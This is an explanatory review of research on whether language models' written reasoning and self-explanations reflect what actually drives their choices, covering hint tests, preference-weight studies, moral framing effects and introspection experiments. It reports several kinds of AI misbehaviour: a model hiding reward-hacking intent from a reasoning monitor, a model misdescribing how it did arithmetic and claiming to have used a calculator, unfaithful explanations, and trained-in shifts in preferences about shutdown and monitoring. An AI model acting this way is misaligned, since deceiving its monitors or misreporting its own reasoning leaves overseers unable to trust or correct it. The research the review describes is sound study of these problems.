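Hint experiments test whether a model's written reasoning gives the real grounds for its answer. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a clue that points to one option, such as an answer attributed to an expert. If the model switches to that option, the clue made the difference, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023 and found that models followed the clues but gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason. When a clue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

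More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a clue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of clue. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9 per cent for clues that appealed to the tendency to agree with the user. Requests for advice often contain such clues. Someone who writes "I'm so excited about this offer, but should I take it?" has shown which answer she hopes for, and a recommendation to accept might depend more on her excitement than on the model's written reasoning about salary.

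These percentages are less precise than they look. Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers, so someone who reads only the answers will miss most of them. Even when a response mentions a clue, its account of how much the clue affected the answer may be wrong.

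Training can make omissions from the written reasoning more common. Brauer and colleagues describe a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that a model trained strongly against a monitor of its written reasoning can still cheat to earn reward, but write reasoning that hides its intent and passes the monitor.

### Which tasks need the text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy questions from a test of general knowledge with hard ones that required graduate-level science. They tracked three things as two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, worked through the questions: what final answer a probe predicted, what the model answered if interrupted, and whether another language model could tell from the text which answer the first model had reached.

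On the easy questions, the probe and the interrupted model were often correct from the start, while the written reasoning continued as if the answer were undecided. On the hard questions, the probe, the interrupted model and the reader of the text all started near guessing and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between how fast the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast, 0.435 against 0.227, so some of its written reasoning on hard questions also lagged behind what the model already represented internally. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on easy questions and 30 per cent on hard ones, with similar accuracy.

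Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 needed more of the text for the same general-knowledge questions, and in the smallest, the probe could read the answer mainly in the second half. Even on easy questions, some of the written reasoning was genuine. When a model wrote that it had made a mistake or suddenly seen the solution, its confidence, as measured by the probe, had usually shifted substantially somewhere in that response.

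A capable model therefore doesn't need written reasoning to recall a fact, judge whether a remark is rude, or make many simple decisions about using a tool. It may write a justification anyway, and that text can still mislead the model. It needs written reasoning when each step depends on the one before and there are too many steps for one pass, as in long calculations, proofs and difficult science questions. The text is also more informative to a reader on such problems. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that it is hard for models to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they must write it out to solve the task.

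A model asked for advice about a job could form an inclination about higher pay and a sick mother's care as soon as it has read the question, then write paragraphs that support it. The text is more likely to change the recommendation when the model has to work out how the closure of the new employer's only customer could affect the mother's care, because that takes several dependent steps. None of these experiments gave a model competing considerations of varying strength, so they don't show how much the first inclination or the later text depends on the balance of reasons.

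## Do the relevant considerations move the model's choices?

If a model weighs pay against distance from family when recommending one of two jobs, a large enough change in either should change its recommendation. A change with no bearing on the decision, such as labelling the jobs "A" and "B" instead of "1" and "2", should not affect it. Researchers can test both predictions without looking inside the model or relying on its explanations.

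### Drugs, policies and software

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one theme, the model had to choose the drug that would do most for patients over five years, based on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (whether patients keep taking the drug). The other two themes were public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every problem involved a trade-off, and none had an official right answer.

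The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in two settings, one with little or no reasoning before the answer and one with more. For each theme and setting, they collected 4,800 choices on 400 problems, varying the order of the attributes and the position of the options. They estimated revealed weights from these choices by logistic regression, the method used for people, and then predicted each model's choices on 100 new problems.

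| Theme | Choices predicted with equal weights | Choices predicted with fitted weights | Named attribute matched the inferred one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 70.3% | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 68.6% | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 68.7% | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All | 69.2% | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the new choices, compared with 63.4 per cent for a rule that picked whichever option was better on more attributes. No rule could have reached 100 per cent, because the models did not always make the same choice when given the same problem again. If a model picks one drug 80 per cent of the time, even the best rule can predict its choice only 80 per cent of the time. Freedman and Toni also compared the predictions with the model's most frequent choice across twelve versions of each problem, and 87 per cent of them matched.

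The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most to each choice. The researchers compared the named attribute with the one that contributed most to the weighted sum. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5, and the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy then contributes 2 and safety contributes 3, so safety is the inferred reason, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

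The named and inferred attributes matched 61 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 37 per cent, for GPT-5-nano choosing software with minimal reasoning, to 85 per cent, for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with more reasoning. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were similar in size, occurring in 42 per cent of the quarter of cases where they were closest and 11 per cent of the quarter where they were furthest apart.

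When the inferred attribute differed from the named one, the inferred attribute was usually the better guide to the choice. In 314 such cases, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the named one. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but chance affects both figures.

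In two further versions of the drug problems, the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, and they were the main reason according to the fitted weights in at most 1.6 per cent. The models were therefore not just counting how often "high" appeared next to each option.

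### What a fitted sum can't establish

Weights fitted to the choices of a model or a person describe the pattern of those choices, but not the process behind them. A weighted sum would predict fairly well even if the chooser looked at only one attribute each time, usually efficacy but sometimes safety. Freedman and Toni therefore call their sum a reconstruction and not "direct access to ground truth".

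They also tried a more flexible model that could give every combination of differences its own probability. It predicted 80.6 per cent of choices, hardly more than the plain sum did. So there was little sign that one fact changed the weight of another, as an employer's coming bankruptcy changes the weight of a salary. But bare ratings such as "safety: medium" offer few opportunities for such interactions, and a language model that handles these ratings well might still miss the bankruptcy in a page of ordinary prose.

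Freedman and Toni conclude that the models behave as if they had priorities among the attributes, at least within one kind of decision. They found similar results when two of the models chose between hospital security plans with six attributes. The sum predicted 85 per cent of one model's choices and 89 per cent of the other's. They do not claim that the priorities carry over to less artificial decisions.

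### What a harbour view is worth

A model can weigh considerations systematically and still weigh them differently from the people it is choosing for. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The 240 choices used the same room features as an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Dividing the weight of a feature by the weight of price gives the amount a chooser would pay for that feature. For example, if a harbour view adds 1.5 to a room's score and every extra 100 Hong Kong dollars subtracts 0.5, the view is worth 300 dollars.

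| Feature (value in Hong Kong dollars per night) | Human guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |
| Beer and wine in the mini bar | 226 | 165 | 304 | 325 |

All three models were more likely to choose a room if it had any of the features and less likely if it cost more, as a sensible chooser would be. Compared with the guests, they gave less weight to the view and much more to the club and free cancellation. GPT-4o's weight for the view was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Four smaller models' choices produced no usable weights, and these models often chose the first room regardless of what it offered.

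The club's description was the longest in the prompt and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues shortened it, the club's value to Llama fell from $1,874 to $864. Some fall was reasonable, because the shorter version left out real benefits. Still, the result suggests that a hotel could make a feature count for more by describing it at greater length.

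Facts about the user moved the weights further. When Gemini was told that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it chose the cheaper room every time. When it was told that a company was paying and wanted the user to be comfortable, its choices implied a value of more than 92,000 dollars a night for the club. That figure is so large because it is calculated by dividing by the weight of price, which had fallen almost to zero. Both shifts were in the right direction, but a student might still pay slightly more for a booking she could cancel.

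### Treats and staples

According to a theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, how people categorize a purchase can also change what matters to them. Someone buying jam would pay more attention to quality if they thought of it as a treat, and to price if they thought of it as a staple. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models against this theory by having them choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Before each choice, the models read a sentence that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase.

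Every model chose the premium version more often after the treat sentences, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Earlier experiments found that people shift in the same direction. Saying that the buyer had just earned a small reward, instead of calling the purchase an ordinary one, raised the rate of premium choices by 248 per cent. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36 per cent.

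Some of this is rational. A buyer who mentions a treat has said something about what she wants, and a good adviser would take that into account. Responding to the gift card is harder to defend, because the buyer kept any unspent money in both versions.

A sentence can raise the rate of premium choices by increasing the weight the model gives to quality or by adding a fixed bonus to anything premium. Suppose the premium jam is 2 points better and 3 points more expensive, and quality and price each have a weight of 1. The total is −1, so the model picks the premium jam 27 per cent of the time. If the treat sentence doubles the weight of quality, the total becomes +1 and the rate rises to 73 per cent. A fixed bonus of 2 would have the same effect. If the premium jam were another point better, however, doubling the weight would give a rate of 95 per cent, and the bonus would give 88 per cent.

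Bordalo's theory predicts that the treat sentence will make buyers give more weight to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues tested this on the models by varying prices and quality in small steps. The treat sentence made the model both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and type of sentence. It had the opposite effect on both in 12 per cent, and the predicted effect on only one of them in the rest. So the models shifted towards premium products as people do, but apparently for different reasons. No people answered the same questions, so the human side of this comparison comes from the theory and earlier studies.

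The models still responded to price and quality. Doubling the price of the premium version lowered the rate at which they chose it by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised the rate by 44 points. The sentences did not consistently affect more capable models less. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted their choices more than Qwen3 32B did, and letting the Qwen models reason first did not reduce the effect.

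### Irrelevant pushes

A model can respond to relevant and irrelevant considerations at the same time. Suppose a model's total for the job offer is +4, which gives a 98 per cent chance of recommending it, and some irrelevant feature of the question subtracts 1. The chance falls only to 95 per cent. If the total had been +0.5, the same subtraction would have lowered the chance from 62 to 38 per cent, making the model more likely to advise against the job than for it. Irrelevant influences should therefore matter most in close calls, which are also the decisions people are most likely to want advice about.

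Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). In dilemmas without a clear answer, adding a story changed the probability of each action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

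Unpleasant stories also changed choices in some clear cases. When one action was plainly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, they made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. Neutral stories had much of the same effect. The effects of unpleasant and neutral stories differed by at most 9 points in any model, so the presence of irrelevant text seems to have affected Llama's choices more than the story's mood did. Mood mattered more when the models judged other people's behaviour. After an unpleasant story, Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an action wrong than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

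These models are small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the main tests. Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. But they did not test people, so their results do not show whether models are more distractible than humans.

### The same quarrel in other words

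In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to judge who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models judged the original posts first and then altered versions. The researchers also measured how often the models changed their verdict on an identical post, and found an average rate of 8.3 per cent.

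| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same post again) | 8.3% |
| Removing a sentence, or adding or changing a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a remark that favours or blames the writer | 10.8% |
| Retelling the quarrel from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

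Trivial details made no more difference than chance. Retelling the story made a large difference, although two reviewers who checked 100 altered posts agreed that the core conflict was the same in all of them. The retellings also removed the forum's usual phrases, so the models may have reacted partly to the text no longer looking like a forum post. The effect of moving the instructions is harder to justify, because neither the instructions nor the quarrel was reworded.

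Verdicts changed mostly in close calls. When a model had originally found no one at fault, alterations to the post changed its verdict 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it had blamed the other person. In one post, a man had asked his anxious girlfriend whether she really wanted caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. The new sentence doesn't change what he did, though a listener might reasonably think less of him for saying it.

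Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the altered posts to people, who might also judge a quarrel differently when someone else tells it. Models that reasoned at length were little better, with 19.4 per cent of verdicts changing across the different ways of asking. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices shifted when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views were untenable.

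### Doing nothing and saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made the most direct comparison with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, giving 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, and this omission bias was stronger in the models.

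Further experiments found a bias towards the word "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both recommends opposite actions. Rewording the question this way shifted people's choices by 4.6 percentage points, and the choices of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

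Both biases seem to come from post-training. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them. The version with only pretraining had neither, and neither bias appeared in Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. So imitating human text is not enough to explain these biases, at least in Llama.

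Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions, in *OMIT the Action*. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put it down if the driver says so, and in the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A driver who wants the deer's suffering to end should say yes in the first and not object in the second. Across the eight models in the main test, the share of dilemmas in which the model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6 to 55 per cent. It was 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 per cent for Grok 4.3, which the researchers tested separately.

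These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. Five additional models, including Claude and Grok, averaged 16.6 per cent on these dilemmas and 7.5 per cent on a random sample from the larger set. The test also cannot separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found. Inaction was always the "no" answer, so a model biased only towards the word "no" would also appear biased towards inaction.

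Writing out reasoning first lowered the average rate of double inaction in the eight models from 30 to 14 per cent. But the rate of choosing action both times, which is equally inconsistent, rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised double inaction to 40 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has answered "no", its later reasoning tends to support that answer.

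Larger models did better within each of the three families that Lee and colleagues compared. For example, the rate fell from 49 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B to 11 per cent in the 70B version. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on a wider range of biases and also found that larger models did better. The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases.

### Three readings of an easily shifted chooser

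The view that models only complete patterns easily explains the shifts, since it implies that choices should depend on wording, and a longer description of the hotel club or a new label for an option changes the wording. The drug problems are harder for this view to explain. Its proponents could say that "safety: high" merely makes that option's letter more likely, by an amount that reflects how much importance people give safety in their writing. But if such associations add up across attributes and the total determines the choice, they amount to a weighted sum. The objection would then have to be that models weigh considerations without understanding, which is different from saying that they don't weigh them.

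If models play characters, each character should weigh considerations in one consistent way, so this view can explain some shifts as changes of character. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict on a post, the models blamed only its writer 38 per cent of the time. When they sent only the post, the figure was 9 per cent, and the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. A judge and a friend might differ in the same way. The bias towards "no" also fits a cautious assistant character that post-training created. In one of the distractor experiments, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered how this might affect the user's decision. It was predicting what someone in that mood would do, although the question was what to do. But no plausible character changes its moral opinions because a label changes from "Case 1" to "(A)", so some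 influences must lie outside the character.

Defenders of the view that models learned to reason can point out that the models responded to the strength of the considerations in combinations the researchers had made up. They can also argue that most of the shifts were in close calls, where people's judgments are unstable too. This is a fair reply to many of the changed verdicts about quarrels, but it works less well for the bias towards "no", which Cheung and colleagues found to be much smaller in people. It also doesn't explain why the most capable models in the shopping experiment were among the most easily swayed by a sentence about treats, unless they treated the sentence as a hint about what the buyer wanted.

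## Can a model say what drove its choice?

If an AI assistant advises a woman against taking a new job, she can ask it why. It may answer that it weighed both sides and that her mother's illness counted most. If she then asks whether it really weighs anything, it may answer that it is a language model and only predicts text. Neither answer is strong evidence of how the assistant reached its advice until someone finds out what produced that answer.

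### Where self-descriptions come from

A model's account of itself has at least four possible sources, and each could produce either answer:

| Source | "I weighed both sides" | "I only predict text" |
|---|---|---|
| Existing text | People often end their advice this way | Articles about chatbots describe them this way |
| Training in self-description | Example answers portray a careful adviser | Example answers deny having thoughts or feelings |
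| The model's earlier output | Its advice lists pros and cons | Its advice is full of stock phrases |
| The process behind the choice | The considerations did settle the recommendation | Familiar wording did settle the recommendation |

A model's explanation of its choice is evidence about the process behind that choice only if the explanation comes from that process. An explanation from another source may happen to be true, but the model would have given it even if something else had driven the choice.

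When a model infers something about itself from its earlier output, the inference is easy to mistake for introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) discusses a model that apparently identified its own temperature setting from text it had written. Temperature changes the scores only after the network produces them, so the model could learn the setting only from the resulting text, and any reader could have made the same guess from that text. Similarly, an assistant that rereads its own pros and cons and concludes that it weighed them has no better evidence than the user does.

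*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of small open models. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues that developers used afterwards. For OLMo 2, those dialogues came to about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. Without the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the models largely went back to describing themselves as a base model would. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to have it.

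Modest answers have the same problem. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that often writes sentences like "I genuinely don't know what I am." Anthropic traced these sentences to training data about the model's character, including data about uncertainty over its consciousness.

A model trained to deny having feelings may still report accurately how much price mattered to its choice, and researchers can check such reports separately. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which covers 115 models, therefore goes too far when it argues that if developers train a model to deny preferences it plainly shows, nobody should trust its reports about its intentions either. A report can also be accurate without describing the model's internal computation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that people's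 accounts of themselves leave out the chemistry of their neurons. If a model explains its advice by saying "Your mother's illness counted for more than the salary", that could likewise be true even though it doesn't mention activations.

### Carrying the one

Researchers can check a model's explanation of its choice only if they know what drove that choice. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that otherwise a true explanation and a merely plausible one get the same score.

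Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a memorised last digit. They then asked the model how it had added the numbers.

The model answered 95. When asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features active as before. In another test, they gave the model a cosine it couldn't work out, and it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

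The model learned to add because correct sums lowered its loss, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Nothing required the explanation to match the method. An outsider would also have guessed that the model carried the one, so the answer fits equally well with the view that models complete patterns and the view that they play a human-like character.

People who ask "How did you get that?" often want a method that works, so it can be reasonable for a model to give one even if it didn't use it. A teacher who knows 7 × 8 by heart might also explain how to work it out. But someone who wants the real reason for a piece of advice would ask much the same question, and they can't tell from the answer which kind of explanation the model has given.

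### Reporting weights that nobody could guess

A model can explain addition by repeating the standard explanation. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out such repetition by giving two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that have no standard explanation.

The researchers invented 100 buyers, each choosing one kind of thing. Macbeth chose flats, for example, and Thor chose refrigerators. Each buyer cared about five attributes, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −60, he preferred low ceilings. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per buyer that followed these weights, but never showed the models the weights themselves.

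They then had the models make new choices for each buyer and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making the choice and report only how heavily it weighted each attribute. These conversations contained no earlier choices from which the model could have inferred its weights.

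The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices:

| Whose preferences, and what training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 buyers, reported by the original models without any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The 100 buyers, after training on their choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The 100 buyers, after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
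| New buyers, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New buyers, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

To train the models to report their choices accurately, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half the buyers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The new buyers had no assigned preferences, so a model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean relied on what it already assumed about his tastes. The training still made its reports more accurate. The trained models came close to the accuracy of people reporting how they had chosen between homes.

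Because the weights were random, a model could not report them accurately by guessing from common sense. A guesser would assume that Macbeth wants a large flat with high ceilings, but the random weights were just as likely to make him prefer small flats with low ones. Such guesses would have an average correlation of zero with the weights. Some of the models' original tastes might have survived the training, and describing those could have made a guesser's reports more accurate. The original models' reports show that this would have helped hardly at all.

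Common sense could explain the starting correlations for the new buyers, because a model probably relies on the same assumptions when it chooses for Jean Valjean and when it makes guesses about him. It explains the later improvement less well, though some of that improvement may come from learning to use the scale. For example, a model that always picks the cheaper cereal might at first give price a weight of +80 to mean that price matters a lot, when the correct weight is −80.

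A more serious problem is that the reports are about Macbeth. Someone who had watched him turn down flats with high ceilings could report that he dislikes them without knowing anything about her own mind. The models had learned from 50 of his choices, so they could have worked out his preferences in the same way. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* argues that studies of models have dropped the comparison with outside observers. The original models were not a fair comparison in this experiment because they had not seen the same choices.

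### True reports with the wrong cause

Training on Macbeth's choices could have given the model a preference for low ceilings and, separately, stored the fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model's report would then be accurate, but it would come from the stored fact rather than the preference. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this problem causal bypassing. If a model trained to take risks has also stored the description "I am risk-seeking", it would keep giving that description even if it became cautious. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this may explain their results, and they take no position on whether their models were introspecting.

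People can be right about themselves in the same way. Someone who has read that most people judge risks by whichever examples come to mind could correctly say that she does too, without ever having noticed herself doing it.

A model that explains its choices from a stored description of its tendencies can be wrong when a choice is unusual. Suppose training has given an assistant both a tendency to put family before pay and a stored description of that tendency. Its explanations will usually be right. But if one user's excitement about a job leads the assistant to recommend accepting it, the assistant may still explain that it put her family first.

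A model's description of itself can also shape its choices. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which training models to claim that they were conscious also changed their preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring. Similarly, training an assistant to say that it puts family first might lead it to put family first. Its report would then match its choices because learning to give that report had changed them.

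To rule out causal bypassing, researchers have to change a model's internal state in a way that could affect its report only through that state. Training isn't precise enough for this, because it can change both the model's preference and its description of that preference. Some researchers have instead added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detects anything.

### When reports catch up with choices

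In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside open models for differences between those that report accurately and those that don't. They trained Qwen3 32B on the choices of 100 buyers with random preference weights, but never trained it to report its preference weights. They tested it at two checkpoints during training.

| Correlation | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
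|---|---|---|
| Choice accuracy (weights behind the choices against the random weights) | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness (reported weights against the weights behind the choices) | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model already chose well at the early checkpoint, but it could hardly describe how it made its choices. By the late checkpoint its reports had become much more accurate, though its choices were only slightly better.

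The training had left the original network unchanged and added a small set of adjustable numbers, called an adapter, to each of its 64 layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers and noted when the model's choices and reports changed. They found that the information about the buyers' preferences was five or six layers earlier at the late checkpoint than at the early one. They suggest that this let the layers that turn information into words use it. If the preferences appear only after those layers, the model can use them to choose but can't report them.

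Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers. When training could change every layer, the model chose well but its reports were poor. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were markedly more accurate. Limiting training to later layers did not have this effect, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer layers to adjust. They do not know why the preferences moved earlier in the larger model without this restriction.

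If a report depends on the same information as the choice, the two tasks should also rely on the same parts of the adapter. To test this, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new buyer. One adapter in each pair built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. All 64 produced accurate choices, but only those built on the late checkpoint produced accurate reports. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed to the choice (c) and to the report (r), then compared the two lists:

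similarity = (c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ) / (length of c × length of r)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose three parts contribute 3, 1 and 0 to the choice. The similarity is 0.89 if they contribute 2, 2 and 0 to the report, and 0.10 if they contribute 0, 1 and 3.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reports still relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49.

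The researchers also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is evidence against a separately stored description, which would not need to share parts with the choice.

The two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure distinguishes groups of adapters better than individual ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but do not come from the process they describe. Among the 100 buyers within the early checkpoint, higher similarity correlated only weakly with more accurate reports (about 0.2). All these preferences were simple weighted sums of five attributes, so the method may not work for the more complicated reasons behind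 a decision about a job and a sick mother.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but the weights they reported were worse than guesses, because they correlated negatively with the weights behind their choices. A model that kept choosing quiet hotels would tend to report that it preferred noisy ones. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they speculate that information stored in later layers may distort the reports.

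Size alone does not make reports accurate, either. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, only the 31-billion-parameter model both chose accurately and reported accurately on its choices, and only under some training settings. Two copies of the same model can therefore choose equally well but differ greatly in how well they explain their choices.

### Predicting one's own answers

A model might be able to predict what it will choose without being able to identify what drove the choice. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of the answers they would give, such as the second character, without writing those answers out. They compared each model with a second model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour.

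A Llama model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for the outsider. The figures for GPT-4o were 49.4 and 36.6 per cent. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves by working out the answer internally and then reporting the part they were asked about. Someone asked for the first letter of the capital of France can similarly think "Paris" and answer "P" without knowing how she remembered it. Self-simulation could therefore let a model report which job it would recommend, but not whether pay or family decided the choice. It should also be harder for long answers, which a model writes over hundreds of passes, and the models did fail to predict features of such answers. They were also poor at predicting when they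 would go along with a user's opinion, which someone seeking advice would particularly want to know.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) challenges the comparison with outsiders. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so one may predict the other badly for reasons unrelated to introspection. A better outsider would be a near-twin, such as the same kind of model trained from a different random start. If a model has special access to itself, its reports should match its own behaviour better than they match its twin's.

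Song and colleagues ran this test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They took pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of them grammatical, and measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability. Then they asked the model which was better English. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed about the harder pairs. On these, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and the answers matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well. The same was true when the models chose the better next word for a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no right continuation.

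However, "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, not about the model. A model could answer it correctly from what it has learned about grammar, even if it assigned the other sentence a higher probability, just as a person can know that a phrase is wrong and still use it. The experiment therefore shows that what a model reports about language can differ from how it uses language, but it is weaker evidence that a model could not report its own tendencies if asked about them.

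Training may also explain part of the disagreement, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, warn that such training may create a new ability for one task instead of strengthening a general one. They also argue that doing better than an outsider is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a separate process that monitors the model's other processes. A model also relies on its own activations when it judges whether a review is positive, which is not normally considered introspection.

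## Can a model detect its own internal states?

A model's reports about its activations are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what the activations represent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by adding a known concept to the activations of Claude models and asking the models whether they noticed anything. Lindsey calls this method concept injection.

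### Planting a thought

The method is a form of steering. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations at one layer just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words.

The model read in its prompt that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its network on half of the trials. It then had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, the software added the pattern, multiplied by a chosen strength, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, it added nothing. The prompt was the same on both kinds of trial, so the model could not use it to tell them apart.

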